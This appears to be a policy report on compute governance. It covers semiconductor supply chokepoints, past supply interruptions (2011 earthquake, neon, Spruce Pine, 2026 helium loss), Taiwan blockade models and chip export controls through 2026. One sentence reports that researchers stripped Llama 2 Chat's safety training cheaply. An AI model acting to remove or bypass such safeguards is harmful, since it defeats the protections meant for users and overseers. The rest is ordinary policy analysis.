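High-purity quartz and chip-grade polysilicon are poor places to control AI, even though both come from very few suppliers, because they are used to make every kind of chip. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. AI processors are large, so their share of the silicon was higher, but even the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need only about 0.05% of a year's chip-grade polysilicon.

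A general shortage of polysilicon or quartz crucibles would affect makers of phones, cars and medical devices long before AI developers, who can pay far more. A government also could not target particular buyers, because nobody can tell which chips a given chunk of polysilicon or crucible will be used to make.

Controls can target AI more precisely further down the chain. The same EUV machine can print both phone processors and accelerators. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, and nearly every data-centre accelerator is for AI or similar heavy computing. However, regulators also have more to watch downstream. There is one EUV supplier and a handful of advanced foundries, but finished accelerators go to many data centres in many countries. Foundries are a good compromise because they are few and they know the design of each chip they make.

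### Falling compute requirements

Each year, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, and each unit of compute gets cheaper. A compute threshold or chip limit that stops a dangerous model today may therefore not stop an equally dangerous one in a few years.

The effect depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which is hard to measure because developers change their algorithms, data and hardware together. The table shows three assumed rates. In the second column, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits for better algorithms to make up the difference. The third column also assumes that the price of computing halves every 27 months.

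| Compute needed for the same ability halves every | Delay for a developer with a hundredth of the compute | Cost in three years of matching a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.8 years | $0.3 million |
| 8 months | 4.4 years | $1.8 million |
| 14 months | 7.8 years | $6.7 million |

Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms also help the leading developers. As long as more compute keeps improving models, the most capable models will come from the few developers with the most chips, and governments can still regulate those developers. Epoch AI's finding that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year supports their argument.

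The reply works well if the danger comes from having the best model, as it might in a military contest, but fails if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. In that case, as Sastry and colleagues accept, compute controls only delay the spread of the ability. They suggest using the delay to build defences, with help from the leaders' larger models.

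The delay may be too short for some tools. By Ansari's figures, chip meters take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, which is longer than the delay in the first two rows of the table. A government that waited for a dangerous model before developing the meters would probably be too late. Customer checks and export licences need no new hardware and could start much sooner.

### Small models, scattered training and the shift to inference

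Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Thresholds low enough to cover such work would also cover many harmless projects. As a compromise, the 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Sastry and colleagues conclude that small models need other kinds of regulation, so their argument applies only to large general-purpose systems.

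Developers might also avoid notice by dividing a training run among many smaller data centres, but slow connections between them make this difficult. Sending two terabytes of updates for a trillion-parameter model takes 160 seconds over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. It takes about one second at 1.8 terabytes a second, the rate at which a Blackwell Ultra chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips. If the data centres had to share updates every few seconds, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Methods that share updates less often would avoid much of this delay.

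Spreading training across sites would weaken some tools much more than others. It makes clusters harder to spot from their size or power use, and Ansari reports that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the work is split between cloud companies. But the developer still needs about as many chips in total, so foundry checks and registries would work as before. The new US rule also counts the combined capacity of linked data centres that work as one.

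A further objection is that compute is moving from training to inference, the running of finished models. This is partly an old trend. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference already accounted for 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 and, according to Nvidia, 80 to 90% of machine-learning work. But improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer has become more important, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, 10²⁶ operations would produce 50 trillion tokens from a trillion-parameter model. A developer could use that much compute on difficult problems without getting any closer to the threshold.

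Limits on chips or rented capacity apply both to training models and to running them (inference). The US remote-access rule, for example, counts the capacity a customer receives for either use, although it exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops. If inference keeps growing in importance, rules about capacity will be more useful to governments than rules about training runs. A small group running a few copies of a stolen model would still escape both kinds of rule.

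### Privacy and concentrated power

Regulators who can see what runs on large computers may learn trade secrets or personal information, and their records would attract spies. The power to switch chips off remotely is even more dangerous, because a hacker or an oppressive government could use it against hospitals, companies or political opponents. Sastry and colleagues also worry that large companies might influence the regulator and use the rules against smaller competitors.

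Some advocates of compute governance propose to exclude consumer devices and small-scale computing, collect as little information as possible, review thresholds at least once a year and allow courts to review decisions. They would also reserve compute controls for harms so large that punishment afterwards would be inadequate. Excluding small-scale computing is the most convincing safeguard. In 2024 they estimated that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so a reporting duty at that level would affect only large companies.

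The safeguards do less to limit the power of one country over another. If a few governments can decide who gets advanced chips, they can use that power for trade or military advantage as easily as for safety. Most of the US measures now in force or pending aim to limit China, and they would do little to make an American developer more careful. They also give China a reason to smuggle chips and build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, fewer of the world's chips will pass through the companies the controls cover, and agreements on AI safety will be harder to monitor.

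### Three predictions

The argument leads to three predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. **Cutting a link stops output.** If a chokepoint supplier stops delivering, its customers' production should fall once their stocks run out. The prediction fails if they keep producing by switching suppliers or changing their process. The best measure is the number of working chips they ship, because prices can jump out of fear even when nobody has run short.

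2. **Denial keeps chips from its targets.** A country or company under controls should end up with much less usable compute than it would otherwise have had. A fall in official sales is not enough to confirm this, because the target may smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy weaker ones in larger numbers or make its own.

3. **A lost link takes years to rebuild.** Even a well-funded newcomer should need years to replace a chokepoint supplier. The time should run from the start of serious funding until customers receive the product in volume at an acceptable yield, since a prototype or a factory opening can come years earlier. If newcomers regularly managed this within a year or two, governments would lose their leverage soon after using it.

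## What happened when supplies were interrupted

Accidents, wars and trade disputes have interrupted several supplies in the chip chain since 2011. These interruptions provide a test of the prediction that losing one link stops output. How long customers face a shortage depends on how long the interruption lasts, how soon a replacement arrives and how much stock they hold. Revenue is a poor measure of the harm, because a shortage can raise a chipmaker's revenue even while the company makes fewer chips.

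### Wafers and car chips after the 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 stopped two wafer plants in Japan, Shin-Etsu's at Shirakawa and the American company MEMC's at Utsunomiya. The research firm IHS iSuppli estimated at the time that the two plants made a quarter of the world's wafers for chips, most of them at Shirakawa. MEMC restarted after about a month. Shin-Etsu began to restart in April and recovered fully around the middle of the year.

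Spot prices for flash memory jumped by almost a fifth on the first trading day after the earthquake, before any fab could have run out of wafers. The shortage traders feared did not happen. Worldwide, wafer makers shipped slightly more silicon by area in the second quarter of 2011 than in the first. Chipmakers had wafers in stock, and other wafer plants, including some of Shin-Etsu's, could make more.

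The earthquake did much more harm by stopping a chip factory. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker with about 40% of the world market for car microcontrollers, lost its plant at Naka until June, and its supply did not return to normal until about September. Carmakers held little stock, and they couldn't easily switch to another company's microcontroller because the software and safety tests are specific to the chip. Carmakers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help repair the plant. Toyota's output in Japan fell by 78% in April from a year earlier. The Naka shutdown explains only some of that fall, because many other parts were missing, but microcontrollers were among the last parts to recover.

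### Japan's licence rule for South Korea in 2019

In July 2019, during a diplomatic dispute, Japan began requiring a separate licence, which could take 90 days, for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; photoresist for EUV; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in flexible screens. In the first five months of that year, Japan had supplied about 44% of South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride and more than 90% of its imports of the other two.

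Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August, but Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running. They had some in stock, and the memory market was in a slump, so a small loss of output would have cost them little. DRAM spot prices rose for a few weeks and then fell back. South Korean companies purified more hydrogen fluoride themselves, and the chipmakers approved it within months.

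Photoresist was harder to replace, but Japan approved the first shipments in August, so nobody found out how long the fabs could have lasted without it. The case is therefore good evidence about hydrogen fluoride but not about EUV resist. It also shows that restricting exports can lose a country's own producers their customers. By 2022, South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride were more than four-fifths below their 2018 level, although Japan's government had meant only to restrict the trade. Japan lifted the rule in March 2023.

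### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine

The lasers in DUV lithography machines make their light in a gas that is more than 95% neon, with small amounts of gases such as argon and fluorine. The gas degrades in use, so fabs have to keep replacing some of it. Steelworks collect crude neon as a by-product when they separate oxygen from air, and specialist companies purify it.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two companies there, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, according to the consultancy TECHCET. Both stopped production. Neon prices in China had already quadrupled between October 2021 and late February, and they rose much further that spring. Estimates of how long chipmakers' stocks would last ranged from a few weeks to a few months.

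No large chipmaker announced a stoppage for lack of neon, and wafer makers shipped a record area of silicon in 2022, about 4% more than in 2021. Weaker demand for chips helped late in the year, but by then most neon stocks would already have run out without new supplies. Chinese companies filled much of the gap. In October 2022, SK Hynix said it was buying 40% of its neon from a South Korean producer.

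Chipmakers also had an earlier warning when neon prices rose by about 600% after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Laser makers responded by cutting the amount of gas their machines used.

### The deposit at Spruce Pine

Miners can extract high-purity quartz only where it formed, whereas producers can separate neon from air anywhere. Stewart's article for the American Ceramic Society traces the purity of the Spruce Pine quartz to the formation of the supercontinent Pangaea, roughly 350 million years ago. Colliding continents pushed the rock up to 15 miles (24 km) underground, where it slowly melted. Hardly any water was present at that depth, so few impurities entered the melt. The melt then cooled over about 100 million years, which gave the quartz time to form large, orderly crystals.

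Sibelco, a Belgian company, and The Quartz Corp, a French-Norwegian joint venture, mine the deposit. Published estimates of their importance seem to conflict, mainly because they count different things:

| Share | Whose share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| 70–90% | Spruce Pine | High-purity quartz for crucibles |
| About 95% | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp | "Ultra-high purity" quartz |
| About 85% | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp and Pacific Quartz (China) | All high-purity quartz shipped in 2023 |

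The 70–90% figure is Stewart's, and the 95% comes from an article published in Semiconductor Digest days after the hurricane. Chen, Thomas and Johnson, analysts at the commodity research firm CRU, give the 85%. Their total covers all material that is at least 99.995% silica, including that used for solar crucibles and optical fibre. The two Spruce Pine producers must therefore have less than 85% of this wider market. But Chen and her colleagues also say that no other company can make the premium grades economically at scale. The share rises with the purity the buyer needs, and makers of chip crucibles need the highest purity.

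### Hurricane Helene

The remains of Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine on 27 September 2024 and halted work at both producers. Semiconductor Digest reported that the storm had damaged 40 miles (64 km) of railway, which might take months to repair, and that the mines could be without power for weeks. It expected chipmakers' extra stocks to last only a few months and predicted higher costs throughout the supply chain.

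On 10 October, 13 days after the flood, Sibelco announced that it had restarted production, and The Quartz Corp followed within weeks. Chen and colleagues report that stocks were sufficient and that the storm caused no acute problems in the market. No large wafer maker announced a cut in output. Wafer shipments in the first quarter of 2025, when a crucible shortage might have begun to show, were about 2% higher than a year earlier.

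The flood came at a lucky time, because the market had much more quartz to spare in 2024 than in 2022. Demand from solar companies had risen from 28,000 tonnes in 2021 to 65,000 in 2023, and the average price of high-purity quartz had risen from under $10 to over $20 per kilogram. By 2024 the solar industry had too many factories and the average price had collapsed, although the best grades held their value.

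Stewart predicts that the world's production of advanced chips would halt within months if Spruce Pine stopped shipping. Stocks were large enough to cover the interruption caused by Hurricane Helene, but it was too short to disprove this prediction or to show how long it would take to replace Spruce Pine's supply.

### Other quartz and synthetic quartz

Replacing Spruce Pine would probably take years. Chen and colleagues expect existing and new producers to add much processing capacity, but they doubt this will yield much high-end material, because few deposits are comparable. A new mine takes a long time to develop, and customers then have to qualify the quartz. Semiconductor Digest says producers could purify other quartz at a much higher cost, though the result would still be less pure.

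Synthetic quartz can be pure enough for crucibles, and its higher price would add little to the cost of a wafer. If a crucible uses 60 kg of quartz, natural quartz costs $20 per kilogram and synthetic quartz costs ten times as much, the synthetic crucible would cost $10,800 more. If half of a 270 kg crystal ends up as finished wafers, that is about 1,000 wafers, and each would cost about $11 more, which a maker of AI processors would hardly notice. Only the inner layer touches the silicon, so a crucible maker could also save money by using synthetic quartz only there. At first there would be too little capacity to make synthetic quartz, so a long stoppage at Spruce Pine would probably reduce wafer output until new plants opened. Solar companies would be outbid for the remaining natural quartz well before chipmakers.

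### Why fabs use helium

Inside an etching machine, plasma heats the wafer from above while a cooled plate holds it from below. The wafer and plate touch at only a few points, and in a vacuum very little heat crosses the gaps between them. The machine therefore feeds helium behind the wafer. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and doesn't react with anything it touches. Without it, the wafer would heat unevenly, and the etch would cut deeper in some places than in others.

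Fabs also use helium for depositing films, lithography, and finding leaks, according to The Straits Times' *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (2026). To check a vacuum chamber, a technician sprays helium around the seals and looks for it inside, since its tiny atoms pass through gaps that stop most other gases. At Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, 40 to 50% of the machines in the fab use helium in some way, its president said in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

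Helium has only poor substitutes. Hydrogen conducts heat even better, but it is flammable. Moses Chan, a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), says neon would work but might cost 10,000 times as much.

### The loss of Qatar's helium

Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before 2026 (Marketplace puts it at about 30%). Most helium is a by-product of natural gas. When a plant chills the gas to make liquefied natural gas (LNG), nearly everything else condenses first, and the operator collects the helium that remains. According to a study by the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, which Okaz summarises in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يضغط على «الهيليوم».. و«هرمز» يكشف هشاشة السوق*, helium supply therefore depends on investment in gas and doesn't respond to demand for helium. Even if chipmakers offer much more for helium, Qatar won't restart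 an LNG plant to supply it.

Sources date the loss of Qatar's helium supply differently because they describe different events. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in late February 2026, and CBS News dates the closure of the Strait of Hormuz to the same month. The closure trapped the helium in the Persian Gulf. In March, Iranian strikes damaged Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar produces it. Missed LNG deliveries began in April for at least one gas customer, the Italian utility Edison.

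The interruption has also been uneven. Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month* reported in June that QatarEnergy was ready to resume production, but fighting flared up again in July. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive said in the autumn that it was producing very little LNG. EnterpriseAM's *Sharjah National Oil Corporation completes the first phase* (2026) reports that QatarEnergy has since told Edison it will deliver nothing before the end of December. By then the interruption will have lasted about ten months.

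Stocks could not have covered ten months. Suppliers ship helium as a liquid at –269 °C, and a container keeps it for only about 45 days before it boils away, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. Helium gas lasts longer but takes up far more room. TECHCET's chief executive, quoted in the same article, puts its leakage at 0.1 to 1% a month, so even a poorly sealed container would lose only about 11% in a year. Some suppliers are drawing on large reserves in underground salt caverns. The US government sold its own reserve in 2024.

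### How Asian chipmakers found other helium

Taiwan was more exposed than any other large buyer. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nearly 88% of Taiwan's combined imports of helium and other rare gases came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea, Japan and Singapore also relied on Qatar.

*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports, based on customs data, that the United States had become the leading source of helium for all three by mid-July. By October, American helium exports had risen by 70% and the spot price had tripled.

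Much of the helium that chipmakers now buy would otherwise have gone to other users. Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium. If supply falls by a third and they still buy as much as before, the amount left for everyone else drops from 80% of the old total to 47%, a cut of about 42%. Other users' experience fits this estimate. A supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half of what it had used the year before, and the laboratory had to choose which of its magnets to keep cold. One of the chipmaker Polar's three suppliers is also rationing its helium, but Polar still plans to double its production capacity.

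China made the shortage slightly worse on 10 July by banning helium exports. *China imposes temporary export ban on helium* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the measure as temporary, but the notice set no end date and listed no exemptions (Avcioglu, *China temporarily bans helium exports with immediate effect*, 2026). China imports about 85% of the helium it uses, so it is unlikely to withhold helium to put pressure on other countries. A Commerce Ministry spokesman said the aim was to secure supplies at home (Xinhua, *China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes*, 2026). Chinese companies had been reselling Russian helium abroad, partly to Europe, and the ban kept that helium in China. An economist expected little effect worldwide because China exports so little (Associated Press, *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking*, 2026).

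Wang (2026) argues in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that the switch has replaced one dependence with another. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. The US government now has more influence over Asian fabs than it did a year ago, though it didn't plan this.

### Whether chip output fell

Wang found that, by the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. It is unclear whether they still avoided it in the autumn, after prewar stocks had run out.

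Memory production continued despite the shortage of supplies. In November, the production lines at Samsung and SK Hynix were "running without a break", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. SK Hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030, which it attributes in its third-quarter results to the difficulty of the newest processes and the time it takes to build fabs. Earlier in the year, the company had told Reuters that there was almost no chance of the shortage of supplies affecting it. The company had an interest in calming its customers, but the later reports support its forecast.

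Wafer shipments also suggest that fabs kept running. SEMI (2026), the industry's global trade body, reports that wafer makers shipped 3,756 million square inches of silicon in the third quarter, 13.4% more than a year earlier and 5.1% more than in the second quarter. Shipments don't measure chip output, but fabs that could not run their etching machines would be unlikely to keep buying more wafers. A chemist Marketplace interviewed in November had not heard of any plant shutting down.

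The evidence is weaker for China. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says helium shortages disrupted companies there earlier in the year, but does not say whether fabs made fewer chips. The totals also do not rule out small losses elsewhere, because demand was so strong that output would have grown despite them.

Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), thinks the shortage would probably end as soon as the strait reopened. However, the March strikes put about 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity out of action for three to five years. If helium output fell in proportion, the world would still be missing nearly 6% of its old supply, though chipmakers could easily avoid the shortfall by outbidding other buyers. QatarEnergy has not made clear how badly the strikes damaged the helium equipment.

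### Models of a blockade or war over Taiwan

None of these interruptions affected TSMC's fabs for long. Estimates of the effects of losing Taiwan's chips come only from models, whose assumptions differ widely.

A 2021 report on the chip supply chain by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimates what electronics companies would lose if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year. *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (Vest, Kratz and Goujon, Rhodium Group, 2022) adds up the economic activity that a blockade would put at risk. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2023* also models a blockade. *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (Bloomberg Economics, 2024) compares a blockade with a war that draws in the United States.

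| Model | Scenario | Result for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association | Taiwan's foundries stop, with no wider conflict | $490 billion of lost revenue for electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade, without sanctions or a military response | Over $2 trillion of activity at risk |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | World output down 2.8%, or $2.7 trillion |
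| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | World output down 5% |
| Bloomberg Economics | War involving the United States | World output down 10.2%, or about $10 trillion |

These figures measure different things. Revenue counts the same value more than once, since the price of a phone includes the price of its processor, while world output counts only the value each company adds. Bloomberg's $10 trillion also includes the effects of a break in trade between China and the West and a financial shock. A war would cause much of that loss even if Taiwan made no chips, though the figure is often quoted as the value of Taiwan's chips. The foundry estimate is the smallest and comes closest to measuring the link alone.

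All the models assume that buyers could replace few of the lost chips within a year. This is reasonable for advanced processors, because no other foundry could make TSMC's designs without changing them. The 2021 report estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. But the models are older than most of the AI boom, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

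A blockade might stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, generates much of its electricity from gas, and has kept only about 11 days of LNG in storage. The government could give the fabs priority for power, but they would still need imported chemicals and spare parts to run for long. A sudden power cut would also ruin some of the wafers in production, and replacing them would take three or four months after the fab restarted.

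If chip production stopped, AI developers could keep training models on the accelerators they already have, but they would get no new ones. If the world's stock of accelerators had been doubling every year, a one-year stoppage would leave developers with half the compute they had expected by the end of that year. A government that cut off the supply of chips would therefore slow AI's growth, but it could not halt AI unless it also switched off the data centres.

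### Which chokepoint tests predicted harm

The table shows how the four conditions for a chokepoint apply to each interruption. A product counts as having a substitute if another supplier could deliver the same thing.

| Product and year | Few suppliers | No substitute | Little stock | Slow to replace | Did customers' output fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, 2011 | Yes | No | No | No | No clear fall |
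| Car microcontrollers, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Neon, 2022 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Crucible quartz, 2024 | Yes | Nearly | No | Yes | No |
| Helium, 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | No | None reported |

Every product had few suppliers, but output clearly fell in only one case, so market share, the figure news reports quote most, did not predict which interruptions would reduce output. Helene did no harm because customers had stocks. The neon and helium interruptions outlasted stocks, but other producers could deliver the same gas within months. Output fell in the one case where customers met all four conditions. This is only a single case, and the customers were carmakers rather than chipmakers, but it resembles the loss of a foundry more closely than any of the materials shortages do.

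These cases are a lenient test because most removed only part of the supply, and chipmakers could pay more than other users for what was left. Chipmakers use a fifth of the world's helium, so in principle they would run short only if an embargo removed more than four-fifths of it. But if ASML stopped selling EUV machines, its customers would have no remaining supply to bid for.

Other suppliers also helped fill the gap, because it was profitable and no government stopped them. American companies sold helium to Asia, and Chinese companies sold neon to South Korea. A government imposing an embargo would try to persuade those suppliers to refuse to sell as well.

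## What export controls on chips and chipmaking tools have achieved

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted tool sales since 2023. China has received far fewer advanced chips than it would probably have bought without the controls, but several Chinese developers seem to have used chips that the United States never approved for sale there. China's government has also kept out many chips that the United States was willing to license.

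### Performance limits and licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the controls aim to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and the recipient. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before this autumn's changes, advanced chips needed a licence to enter about 40 countries, or to go anywhere in the world if the recipient was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the rule by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary.

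BIS can still approve exports that require a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant can justify an exception, while "case-by-case review" lets it decide either way. Officials can therefore change how many chips reach China by changing the review policy, without changing the technical limits.

The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept their full arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and introduced a new measure:

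performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Without a limit on performance density, a designer could stay under a limit on total processing performance (TPP) by selling small, fast dies for customers to join together. According to National Law Review (2023), the new limits took effect on 16 November 2023 and kept the licence requirement for the whole of China.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Data-centre chips needed a licence if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a die of 814 mm², which gives it a density of 2.9, so it came in just under both limits. Its memory supplies 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's. It needs only 37 operations per byte to run at full speed, compared with 281 for the B200. That makes it poor for training but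 good for running models, where memory is often the bottleneck. So when the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it based the limit on memory and data-exchange speed.

### Goods made outside the United States

Most advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan, so controls on American exports alone would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to some foreign goods made with US technology, software or equipment. For example, TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials and other American companies, so an accelerator it makes for a Chinese designer falls under US law even if the chip never enters the United States. A foundry that ignored the rule could lose access to American machines, parts and service.

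The United States used this power against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, in 2020 and extended it to advanced chips in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied it to chipmaking tools. A machine made in Singapore or South Korea can now need a US licence for export to China if it contains even one chip made with US technology. The bureau exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

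The same package restricted HBM. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new product categories and eight revised ones, covering memory, tools and related software. Exporting HBM requires a licence if it supplies more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack supplying 1.2 terabytes a second from about 120 mm² reaches five times this limit. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that BIS also added 140 companies and other bodies to the Entity List, which means that exporting even ordinary goods to them can require a licence.

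### Dutch and Japanese tool controls

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. From September 2023 it also required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. A year later it added two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had already claimed authority over in some cases. In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment. Japan began licensing 23 kinds of tool in July 2023, including equipment for deposition, etching, cleaning and lithography. Neither country's rules name China, but Japan made licences easier to get for exports to 42 friendlier destinations.

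These controls did not reduce China's total purchases of tools. Chinese buyers accounted for about 14% of ASML's machine sales in 2022 and nearly half in the second quarter of 2024. The share rose because other customers were buying less, ASML was working through old orders, and Chinese companies, expecting tighter rules, bought early. The US House committee on China found in October 2025 that the five largest toolmakers had sold about $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Most of these sales were legal because the controls cover only certain tools or certain buyers.

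Total sales of chipmaking tools to China are a poor test of the controls, because the controls were meant to change which tools China could buy. They have kept EUV machines out of China, so Chinese foundries have had to make their finest layers with multiple patterning on immersion machines. But older tools bought in large numbers can support advanced production, especially if a fab that makes ordinary chips shares them with one that makes restricted chips.

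### From October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences for advanced chips and for tools going to advanced Chinese fabs |
| July and September 2023 | Japan and then the Netherlands begin licensing advanced tools |
| October 2023 | The US adds the density limit and covers the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM and more tools |
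| January 2025 | The US introduces foundry checks and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 |
| May 2025 | The US says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July and August 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |
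| November 2026 | The US restricts remote access, adds licence countries and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule |

Approving H200 exports was a much larger concession than approving H20 exports, because the H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company could ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and its exports could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own users. Eligible chips also faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on the way to China.

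The controls have applied to models as well as hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a later government letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Foreign access to the more widely used of the two resumed on 1 July 2026, with tighter safeguards.

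Besides restricting rented computing, the November rule means that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also adds the United Arab Emirates to the destinations that need licences, with an exception for approved companies. It warns that chip designers in some friendly countries, notably Israel, face immediate disruption at foundries unless BIS has already approved them.

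In December 2026 the United States still bars exports of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. It allows vetted Chinese companies to buy two Hopper chips, the H200 and H20, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, but Nvidia no longer ships Hopper chips to China.

### Nvidia's sales and the chips in Hong Kong

Before the controls, Nvidia made 20 to 25% of its data-centre sales in China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was just over 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter.

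The fall is large, but US controls did not cause all of it. Chinese companies might have spent less than American ones anyway, and the 2% excludes smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and weaker products. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card had a TPP of 2,000, together they would match the peak speed of about 380,000 H100s, though slower links between cards would make them less useful for large training runs.

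The Chinese government has also become a barrier to H200 imports. Official statements in July 2026 still described shipments as "minimal". CNA reports that about 600,000 H200s were later waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large imports. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that running the chips in Hong Kong would not solve the problem, because the city can't supply enough power for them.

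The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s if each cost $30,000. That is closer to the number that seems to have entered mainland China. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in earlier quarters, or some of the Hong Kong stock may still belong to Nvidia or its partners.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Beijing's restrictions probably limited H200 sales to China more than Washington's did for much of 2026.

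Prices in China reflect how scarce the chips are. CNA's source says a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. An eight-chip Blackwell server cost over 20 million yuan (about $3 million). That is roughly five times the $560,000 that eight GPUs would cost at $70,000 each, a price based on a large project in Malaysia. Some of the premium compensates sellers for the risk of breaking the law, and growing demand has raised it further.

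### The dies TSMC made for Huawei's chips

In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC traced the design to an order from another Chinese company, Sophgo, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

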